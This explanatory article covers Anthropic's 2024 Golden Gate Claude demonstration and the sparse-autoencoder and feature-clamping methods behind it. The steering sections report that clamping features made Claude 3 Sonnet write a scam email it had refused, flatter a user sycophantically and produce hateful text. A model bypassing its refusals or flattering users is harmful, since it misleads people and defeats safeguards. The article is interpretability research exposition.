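# Golden Gate Claude: Anthropic's public demonstration of a clamped feature in May 2024

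## What Anthropic released in May 2024

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of the chatbot Claude that the American AI company Anthropic opened to the public for about 24 hours from 23 May 2024. Visitors to claude.ai could click a logo of the Golden Gate Bridge to chat with a model that brought most answers round to the bridge. If asked how to spend ten dollars, for example, it could suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic researchers had found a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they produced this behavior by holding that pattern far above its normal range, without instructing the model to talk about bridges.

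Users reached the altered model by clicking an icon that was easy to miss. In Pantsbuild's *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, a chat thread from a software project, one user followed Anthropic's link and got what looked like the regular Claude before noticing the icon. The altered model's replies had a notice under them, which Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, copied out. According to the notice, the model was experimental and demonstrated a technique from Anthropic's recent work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It ended, "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model." The same two sentences appear repeatedly under the replies in *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024), a transcript that the user riceissa posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

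On Tuesday 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had extracted millions of features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet and could change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper used the Golden Gate Bridge as its main example. Some readers wanted to try it themselves. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, reproduces a post by the X user roon, who complained that every minute without access was wasted. Anthropic released the public version on Thursday 23 May. It offered the model "for a short time" in its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), and "for a limited time" in a post on X that day, which TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* reproduces. Neither the announcement nor the post gave an end date.

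The better evidence suggests that the demonstration ended on 24 May, about 24 hours after it began on the 23rd. Anthropic later added a note to its announcement saying that the model had been online for a 24-hour period, and repeated the figure in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet. Willison posted his pretzel recipe at 8:17 am on 24 May, then added an update saying that the model seemed to have gone, roughly 24 hours after release. Two other accounts differ. Claude101's *What Is “Golden Gate Claude”?* (2024), an unofficial guide, dates the launch to 24 May and the end to the 25th, which may only reflect a difference in time zones. UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a university blog post written the following week by someone who had used the model, describes it as available "for a few days". The exact hour it ended is harder to establish. riceissa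 created the GitHub transcript at 20:16 on 24 May, but the page does not show the time zone, and the conversation could have been saved after the model was taken down.

Golden Gate Claude was built on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Sonnet was the middle of the three sizes in Anthropic's Claude 3 family, larger than Haiku and smaller than Opus (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). Templeton and colleagues specify that they used the fine-tuned model, version 3.0, which was released on 4 March 2024 and was still in production when they wrote. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Eight months before this work, the same team had applied its method to a toy model with a single layer, and it chose Sonnet to find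 out whether the method would work on a large model. This choice also meant that the public demonstration altered a model people were already using for their work.

Anthropic said it released Golden Gate Claude "to let people see the impact our interpretability work can have." The company said that being able to find and alter a concept inside Claude made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how such models work. It distinguished this method from system prompts and fine-tuning. An operator could use a system prompt, which is text placed at the start of every conversation, to tell Claude to pretend to be a bridge. Fine-tuning on bridge-themed text would produce a new model whose workings were as obscure as the old one's. Anthropic instead made what it called "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It added that the same technique could change the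 strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception, and so might one day help make models safer.

A visitor to claude.ai could not check most of this, because a chat window shows only text, and a well-written system prompt could have produced much similar text. To assess the claim about the mechanism, readers need the paper and some of its vocabulary.

### Tokens, activations and features

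A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the tokens so far, computes which one is likely to come next, adds a token to the text and repeats the process. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and the numbers these layers produce are the model's activations. The model's weights are set during training and then stay fixed, while its activations are computed anew for every text. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by changing the activations, so Claude101's account is wrong to say that the researchers adjusted the weights of neurons.

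For each token, the model keeps a running list of activations called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and from the lists for earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. Anything added at a middle layer stays in the stream for every later layer to read, unless one of them cancels it. This is why a change at one middle layer can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

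Activations encode a great deal, but "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader", as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a later Anthropic paper, puts it (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic explained in its summary that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, so a reader cannot look for one number that tracks bridges and another that tracks sarcasm. The company compared neurons to letters, because a letter means little alone and the same few letters make up every word in the dictionary.

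Templeton and colleagues start from two hypotheses about how this works. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a neural network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in a space of *D* dimensions. They call such a direction a feature. A list of *D* numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in that space. If the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, the arrow for the current token extends some way along the bridge direction, and the further it extends, the more strongly the feature is present. Several features can be present at once because vectors can be added together.

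The second is the superposition hypothesis. A space of *D* dimensions has room for only *D* directions at right angles to one another, and a model trained on much of the internet has presumably learned far more concepts than that. It can fit them in if the directions are only nearly at right angles. As a simplified example, three arrows of length 1 can start from the same point in a two-dimensional plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing one concept. The dot product of a vector with a concept's arrow (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how much of that concept the vector contains. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative ones to zero gives exactly the right answer. When the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 1 halfway between them,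 and the measurements are ½, ½ and −1. The right two concepts still show up, but at half their true strength.

So three concepts fit into two dimensions, provided that they seldom occur together. Most concepts seldom do: few sentences are about both a suspension bridge and the immune system. More dimensions also make the interference much milder. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a dot product of only about 0.01, against the −0.5 of the arrows in the plane. (Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so 10,000 is purely an illustration.)

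Not everyone in the field accepts the superposition hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence. His main example is InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to be full of mixed neurons. He blames ordinary flaws in the network's design and weak tools for examining it. He reports that with later design improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right about language models too, Anthropic's search for features beyond individual neurons may have been less necessary than it seemed in 2024. The bridge demonstration would still hold, because turning up a concept requires finding a direction and pushing along it, and the reason individual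 neurons looked mixed makes little difference to that.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Dictionary learning is the task of recovering a very large set of features from a model's activations alone, assuming that each activation vector is a sum of a few of those features. Templeton and colleagues used a version called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the large model's activations. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer, the decoder, produces an approximation of the original vector from that list.

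For feature number *i*, the encoder computes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one token, a vector of *D* numbers, which the researchers first rescale so that its squared length averages *D*. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned numbers with one row for each of the *F* features. Row *i*, written $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$, is the pattern for feature *i*, and the SAE takes its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$, as in the example of the three arrows. The learned number $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU then replaces any negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A negative $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ therefore works as a threshold, so that a faint resemblance to the pattern does not count. The final result, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$,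 is how strongly feature *i* is present at this token.

The decoder goes the other way:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a learned vector that is the same for every token. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is column *i* of a second learned table, and its *D* numbers give the direction of feature *i* in the model's space. The sum adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

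Training adjusts both tables and both sets of constants to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

Its two parts are

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

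The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training data, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. *R* is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. *S* penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5, controls the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes the SAE to describe each token with a few features that fit well. Without it, the SAE could copy its input by activating thousands of features at a time, and none of them would need to mean anything. The penalty includes the length of the decoder column because the SAE could otherwise avoid nearly all of it by making every $f_i$ tiny and the columns correspondingly long. The paper defines a feature activation as the product of the two, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$.

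The sparsity penalty also weakens features that should be active. Mowshowitz highlights this problem, called shrinkage, from the paper's list of limitations. The researchers think it substantially harms the results.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Sonnet. The stream is smaller than the model's other internal layers, so the work took less compute. It also collects what all the earlier layers have added, which in theory helps with features spread across several of them. They expected the middle of the network to hold more abstract concepts because it is some distance from both the raw input and the choice of the next word. Their largest SAE had 33,554,432 features, of which fewer than 300, or less than one in 100,000, were active on an average token.

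Those few hundred features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The rest, up to about a third, is reconstruction error, which is what the large model computes and the SAE fails to reproduce. The paper uses "feature" both for the directions that the model is supposed to contain and for the units that the SAE learns. The two may not coincide, and Templeton and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous way to test whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. The SAE also doesn't label its features. Training produced some 34 million numbered directions, and somebody then had to work out that number 31,164,353 was related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

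## How the bridge feature was found and what it responds to

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The SAEs' training data was text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data, with no images and no conversations in the format Claude uses with the public.

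Many features in the larger SAEs turned out to be useless. The researchers called a feature dead if it was never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, and the dead share rose steeply with size:

| SAE | Features | Dead | Live (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features. The team expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features.

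The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger SAE trains for fewer steps. The team tried many combinations of the two, found that the lowest achievable loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased, and used this analysis to decide how long to train the largest SAE. A low loss only means that the SAE rebuilds the activations well from a few features, so the team still had to test whether a person could make sense of those features.

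### Naming feature 34M/31164353

The paper calls the bridge feature 34M/31164353, after the SAE it comes from and its number there. To work out what a feature stands for, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most, taken from two large public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl. The paper prints five of the bridge feature's strongest examples, and all five name the bridge. One is about a park next to it, another is about a group hurrying to see it before sunset, and a third seems to be film dialogue about a fort by its anchorage.

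The team also searched for features of particular concepts. In one study they gave Sonnet short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any description specifically matched the concept. Many concepts had no feature of their own. Sonnet could list every London borough, for example, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34M SAE.

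Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often the training text mentioned it. In an SAE with 12 million live features, a concept had about an even chance of having one if it appeared once in every 12 million tokens, or slightly less often. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features for the same chance. The Golden Gate Bridge is presumably famous enough to have appeared much more often than once in 12 million tokens.

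### The specificity test

The examples that activate a feature most strongly may not show what it usually responds to. Templeton and colleagues therefore tested specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. In their earlier work on a toy model, they had picked features for things like Arabic script, which a program can check for in each token. No program can list every token about the Golden Gate Bridge, so this time they used a language model as the judge.

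They drew about 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training data, leaving out zeros. They then gave the texts to Claude 3 Opus with the activating words highlighted, and asked it to score how well the proposed description fitted:

- 0: the feature is completely irrelevant to the passage
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them
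- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted words

Finally, they plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation. They also checked some of the scores by hand, which matters because Opus belongs to the same model family as Sonnet.

Opus rated all the texts that strongly activated the feature as highly consistent with the description. The scores fell as the activation weakened. The feature also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, tourist attractions and monuments.

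The researchers suggest several explanations for this drift and don't choose between them. Sonnet might use a feature's strength to represent how confident it is that the concept is present, or the feature might be strong for central cases and weak for related ideas. In either case, the weak activations would carry information. Alternatively, the SAE might separate features badly, or directions that are not quite at right angles might interfere with each other inside Sonnet, in which case some of the weak activations would be noise. The description "Golden Gate Bridge" could also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strength.

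*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that sort texts into categories. One feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle. It responded more weakly to "shuttle" in a sentence unrelated to space and to "enterprise" in a sentence about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. These weaker responses seem to reflect shared words more than related ideas.

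*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the feature's weak activations make its name misleading, and compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". According to the post, Anthropic's own scoring rates the median text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. The post also estimates, from the published graph by eye, that under 10 per cent of activations are strong enough for the name to fit.

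In reply, a commenter suggested weighting each activation by its size, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. For example, if 90 of a feature's 100 activations are at a tenth of its maximum and the other 10 are at eight tenths, the strong ones are 10 per cent of the cases but 47 per cent of the total activation. Templeton and colleagues likewise argue that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. They add that rounding very weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

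Both sides seem right, for different uses. If an alarm went off whenever the feature was above zero, most of its alarms would be false. Turning the feature up, as Anthropic did for the public demonstration, depends on the strong end of the range, where the evidence is good. But the test could only cover strengths the feature reaches on ordinary text, and the paper's best-known experiment set it to ten times its maximum.

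The researchers chose the bridge feature for this test because it was easy to interpret, so its good result is weak evidence about the other 12 million live features. For a fairer comparison, they took 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons on average, and they also scored higher on the 0-to-3 scale.

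The team also checked whether SAE features were copies of single neurons. For 82 per cent of a random sample from the 1M SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is very high compared with chance, since a simulation with random numbers did not reach even 0.02. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the features redundant, because a neuron can carry some information about a concept and still be a poor indicator of it. The team compared a random set of features with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

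### Other languages and pictures

The bridge feature responds to text about the bridge in several languages, which makes it much more interesting than a detector for the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues ran a basic check with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English text in brackets that the feature might have responded to. In all six sentences, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the SAE.

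The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge. Sonnet can take images as input, but the SAE was trained only on text. Sonnet probably represents photographs and written mentions of the bridge in similar directions, and the SAE learned that shared direction from text.

This evidence is weaker than the specificity test. The researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the images show that the feature can respond to a picture but not how often it does. Anthropic told the public that the feature activates when Claude encounters "a mention (or a picture)" of the bridge. That is true of the published examples, but nobody had measured whether it holds in general.

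### Neighbours and splitting

Each feature is a direction, so the researchers could measure how close two features are. They used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two directions divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_2\,\|\mathbf{b}\|_2}$$

Templeton and colleagues measured how close two features are by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Near the bridge feature, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Further away were features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County near San Francisco, followed by tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland and the Médoc wine region in France. Anthropic's summary also lists features for the Golden State Warriors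 basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

Nobody gave the SAE a map or a list of related topics, so this arrangement must come from Sonnet's activations. It is only partly geographical. The features for a film and a basketball team are close to the bridge feature because people write about all three in connection with the same city. The overlap between neighbouring directions may also partly explain why the bridge feature is weakly active on other landmarks.

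The three SAEs divided this neighbourhood differently. The 1M SAE had one San Francisco feature, the 4M SAE had two, and the 34M SAE had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger SAEs also added concepts that the smaller ones had missed. The 4M and 34M SAEs had a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature, which the 1M SAE lacked.

The bridge feature depends partly on the size of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The 1M SAE had a feature for popular tourist attractions that was active on the bridge, but also on the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel. Turning up that feature would presumably have produced a different demonstration. An SAE much larger than the 34M one might split the bridge feature, perhaps into one for the bridge as a sight and one for its traffic.

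It is also unclear how reliably a new SAE would find the same features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the safety-related features Anthropic had listed from the 1M and 34M SAEs, and found a counterpart in the 34M SAE for only 7 of the 22 features from the 1M SAE. A commenter replied that Anthropic's list was probably incomplete, and was 80 per cent confident that at least some of the missing counterparts existed. Settling this would have required access to Anthropic's data.

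### Sensitivity

The bridge feature is specific if the bridge is present whenever the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is active whenever the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues did not measure sensitivity rigorously, and the six Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check. They explain that it is hard to produce texts about a concept without bias. A feature may also stand for something narrower than its label, so texts chosen by the label would be an unfair test.

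*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes, as a simple first step, searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the feature is on each occurrence. If the feature were often inactive on the phrase, that would be an important limitation.

A later study suggests that an easily interpretable feature can still fail to activate on many relevant passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, examined SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones without a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

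The quality of the new passages does not explain the failures. Human raters judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. These figures suggest that the bridge feature probably responds to most mentions of the bridge, but that is only a guess, because Sonnet is a different model and the bridge feature's SAE is more than thirty times larger than any that Tian and colleagues tested. They also had to leave out rare features and features that depended on longer passages.

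One known cause of poor sensitivity is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in every language-model SAE they tested (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). Suppose an SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the sparsity penalty is lower if only one is. Training can therefore add some of the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature, which leaves the general feature at zero on a word it should detect. In the same way, if the 34M SAE had a separate feature for the construction of the Golden Gate Bridge, the main bridge feature might not activate on a passage about how the bridge was built. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *C$^{2}$R* proposed a training penalty meant to reduce both splitting and absorption.

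All of these measurements record how the bridge feature responds when Sonnet takes in a text or a picture. Even better figures for sensitivity would not show whether the feature affects what Sonnet writes. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something without having any function, because later layers might not use it. To test whether the bridge feature has an effect, they had to change its activation and compare Sonnet's answers.

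## How the clamp worked and what it did in the laboratory

Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature's effect with feature steering, which means changing a feature's activation while the model runs and seeing how its output changes. They clamped the feature, holding its activation at a chosen value whatever the text was about. Sonnet's weights and the prompt stayed the same.

The team needed a test like this because a feature's activation turned out to be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. In a separate experiment, they set other features to zero one at a time and measured the change in Sonnet's next word. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most weakened the right answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Yet the Lakers feature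 was only the 70th most active on that prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Across two prompts, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

### Changing one number at the middle layer

Sonnet processed the text as usual up to its middle layer, where the researchers had trained the SAE. There they intervened in four steps:

1. They ran the residual stream through the SAE, which gave them the feature activations and a rebuilt vector.
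2. They subtracted the rebuilt vector from the original and kept the difference, the reconstruction error.
3. They replaced the bridge feature's activation with the chosen value and rebuilt the vector with that one change.
4. They added the reconstruction error back and let Sonnet's remaining layers run on the result.

They did this for every input and at every token position, so the clamp applied to the user's question as well as to the answer, which the model processes token by token as it writes. By the time Sonnet began an answer, every word of the conversation carried a strong signal for the bridge, which later layers could draw on. The layers before the middle one still worked normally, though their input included text the altered model had already written.

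The four steps reduce to a single addition. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the original vector at one token and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the SAE's rebuilt version, so that

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \text{error}(\mathbf{x})$$

Let $a$ be the bridge feature's current activation, $c$ the clamped value, and $\mathbf{d}$ the feature's direction, which is its decoder column divided by the column's length. The bridge feature contributes $a\mathbf{d}$ to the rebuilt vector. Replacing $a$ with $c$ gives

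$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - a\mathbf{d} + c\,\mathbf{d} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c-a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Adding the reconstruction error back gives

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c-a)\,\mathbf{d} + \text{error}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} + (c-a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

In words:

**new activations = old activations + (clamped value − current value) × feature direction**

The other 34 million or so features drop out of the formula, and so does the reconstruction error. The error matters because the SAE fails to reproduce up to about a third of the variance in Sonnet's activations. If the researchers had passed on the rebuilt vector without the error, Sonnet would have lost that part of its activations at every token, and some of its odd behaviour might have come from the loss. Instead, they directly changed only the amount of the bridge direction.

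The formula uses only a small part of the SAE. One encoder row and its threshold are enough to compute $a$, and one decoder column supplies $\mathbf{d}$. A company could therefore run a model with one clamped feature at almost the same cost as the ordinary model, although Anthropic didn't describe in its announcement how it ran the public version.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bridge feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data was 5. A multiplier of 10 then sets the clamped value at 50. In a text about tax returns, the feature is at 0, so the clamp shifts the activations by 50 along the bridge direction. In a text that mentions the bridge, the feature might already be at 4, so the clamp shifts the activations by only 46.

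A simpler method would be to add 50 everywhere, which would put the first text at 50 and the second at 54. At 10× the two methods give nearly the same result, because the feature's value is normally between 0 and 5, so the clamp adds between 45 and 50. They differ much more at low settings. Clamping to 1× puts both texts at 5, while adding 5 puts them at 5 and 9. Clamping to zero removes the feature from a text about the bridge, which adding zero would leave unchanged.

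A clamped value can also be negative. The encoder never produces a negative activation, but the researchers can put one into the decoder, which gives a vector that points away from the concept. With the same invented numbers, a multiplier of −10 would shift the tax text by −50 and the bridge text by −54.

### What Sonnet answered at 10×

The team ran its steering experiments on prompts in the human-and-assistant format that Sonnet normally uses. In the best-known experiment, they asked the model "what is your physical form?" According to Anthropic, it usually answers with something like "I have no physical form, I am an AI model". When the team clamped the bridge feature to 10× its maximum activation, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…".

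For comparison, Templeton and colleagues clamped a transit infrastructure feature from their 1M SAE to 5× its maximum. This feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. The clamp made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have, a much milder effect than making it claim to be one. The two experiments used different features from different SAEs, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to the lower multiplier.

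Sonnet's ordinary answer is the control in each experiment. A chatbot may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, but Sonnet is very unlikely to have claimed to be a bridge by chance, so the clamp almost certainly caused the change.

The experiments also support the feature's label. The researchers chose the label by looking at texts in which the feature was active. When they turned the feature up in conversations where it was inactive, Sonnet wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. This would not have happened if the feature were only active near mentions of the bridge and had no effect on later layers.

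Their other steering experiments help to rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would produce talk of bridges. The positive clamps pushed Sonnet towards the concept on the feature's label, and the two negative ones pushed it away:

| Feature | Multiplier | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Sonnet alternated between racist text and condemning itself for it |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | It claimed to be the bridge |
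| Scam emails | 10× | It wrote a scam email after refusing without the clamp |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | It mentioned a bridge |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | It called a user an "unmatched genius" for inventing an old saying |
| Addition in code | 5× | It treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition, and answered 3 |
| Errors in code | 3× | It invented an error message for correct code |
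| Errors in code | −5× | It ignored a bug and gave the output of the corrected code |
| AI assistant | −2× | It called itself "a person who is here to help you" |

These are mostly single examples, and the paper doesn't report how many prompts or attempts the team went through to find them. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Mowshowitz called selection effects "an obvious danger" and asked how far the paper showed typical results. One clear case is enough to show that the bridge feature can affect Sonnet's answers, but selection could make the clamp seem to work more often than it does. Anthropic wrote that the altered model brought up the bridge "in answer to almost any query", but neither its summary nor the paper gives a rate.

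In its summary, Anthropic went further, arguing that because changing the features changed Sonnet's behaviour to match, the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The experiments support the claim about use less well. They show that later layers can respond to the bridge direction when it is ten times stronger than in any text the SAE saw, but not how much Sonnet relies on that direction when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco. Setting the bridge feature to zero on such questions, as in the Kobe Bryant test, would measure this more directly, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

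### Why the multiplier had to be so high

A setting of 1× matches the feature's strongest response to any text in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues found that they typically had to go outside the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a feature is usually active together with several others of related meaning.

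The paper contains a good example of such a group, though it appears in a passage about how to search for features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the 34M SAE were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- a feature for words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- a feature for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
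- a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

A real mention of the bridge therefore sends later layers several related signals, while the clamp sends only one and the rest of the activations still represent a conversation about something else. If each of the five features had a value of 5, to use invented numbers again, they would add up to 25, and clamping one of them to its maximum would supply only a fifth of that. This is simplified, because the five directions differ and later layers need not simply add them up, but it shows why a single feature might need several times its usual strength.

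The explanation is plausible, but the paper includes no test of it. The team could have raised all five features together and checked whether a lower multiplier was enough. Shrinkage may also contribute, because it probably made the recorded maximum, which the researchers used as their unit, somewhat too low. A clamp at 10× the recorded maximum would then be less than 10× the true one.

The multiplier needed to produce an interesting change varied from feature to feature. The team typically experimented with values between −10 and 10, so the bridge experiment was at the edge of the usual range and the one on hatred and slurs was well beyond it. At around 100× in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. The paper doesn't specify where between 10× and 100× clamping the bridge feature would have this effect.

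A rough calculation suggests why the breakdown happens. The rescaled activations have an average squared length of *D*, so if *D* were 10,000, which is again only an illustration, a typical vector would have a length of about 100. With an invented maximum of 5, the clamp at 10× would add a piece of length 50, roughly at right angles to the rest. The new length would be

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 50^2} \approx 112$$

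At 100×, the clamp would add a piece of length 500, and the new length would be

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 500^2} \approx 510$$

Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. If Sonnet does too, a later layer would receive the original content at about 89 per cent of its usual strength in the first case (100 ÷ 112), but at only about 20 per cent in the second (100 ÷ 510). The signals for the question, the grammar and the answer so far would all be weak compared with the signal for the bridge. With nearly the same overwhelming signal at every position, it isn't surprising that the model would keep repeating one token. The real figures for Sonnet may be quite different, but any feature will overwhelm the rest if the multiplier is high enough.

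### Which multiplier the public version used

The 10× figure comes from the experiment in the paper. In its announcement of Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic wrote only of turning up "the strength" of the feature, and it gave no multiplier there or in its summary of the paper. In a later post about a different experiment, Anthropic described the demonstration as activation steering, the general name for changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. It said it had injected representations of the bridge into the model's activations, but again did not mention a strength.

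The public version may also have run at 10×, but this is only a reasonable guess. The announcement refers readers to the paper for what happens when Anthropic turns the feature up, and then offers "this model" to the public. It also says that the model will probably describe the bridge if asked what it imagines it looks like, an answer similar to the one in the laboratory. But other settings might produce the same behaviour. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to adjust the strength, since it needed only a few good examples for the paper but wanted a chatbot that thousands of strangers could talk to.

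### Prompts, fine-tuning and "surgical" change

Anthropic contrasted its method with system prompts and fine-tuning, which could also produce a chatbot obsessed with a bridge. A system prompt telling Claude to pretend to be the Golden Gate Bridge would presumably activate the bridge feature too, but within its normal range and along with features for instructions and role play. The clamp raises only the bridge feature. Nothing in the conversation tells the model to talk about the bridge, so there is no instruction for the model to refuse or for a user to override.

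When the researchers asked Sonnet to write an email asking someone to send them money, it refused and said that this would be unethical and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason. They then clamped the scam-email feature to 10× and repeated the request word for word. This time Sonnet wrote an email asking for $1,000,000 and promising to repay it with interest, so the clamp must have overcome the refusal. Anthropic pointed out that users of its models can't clamp features because they have no access to the activations.

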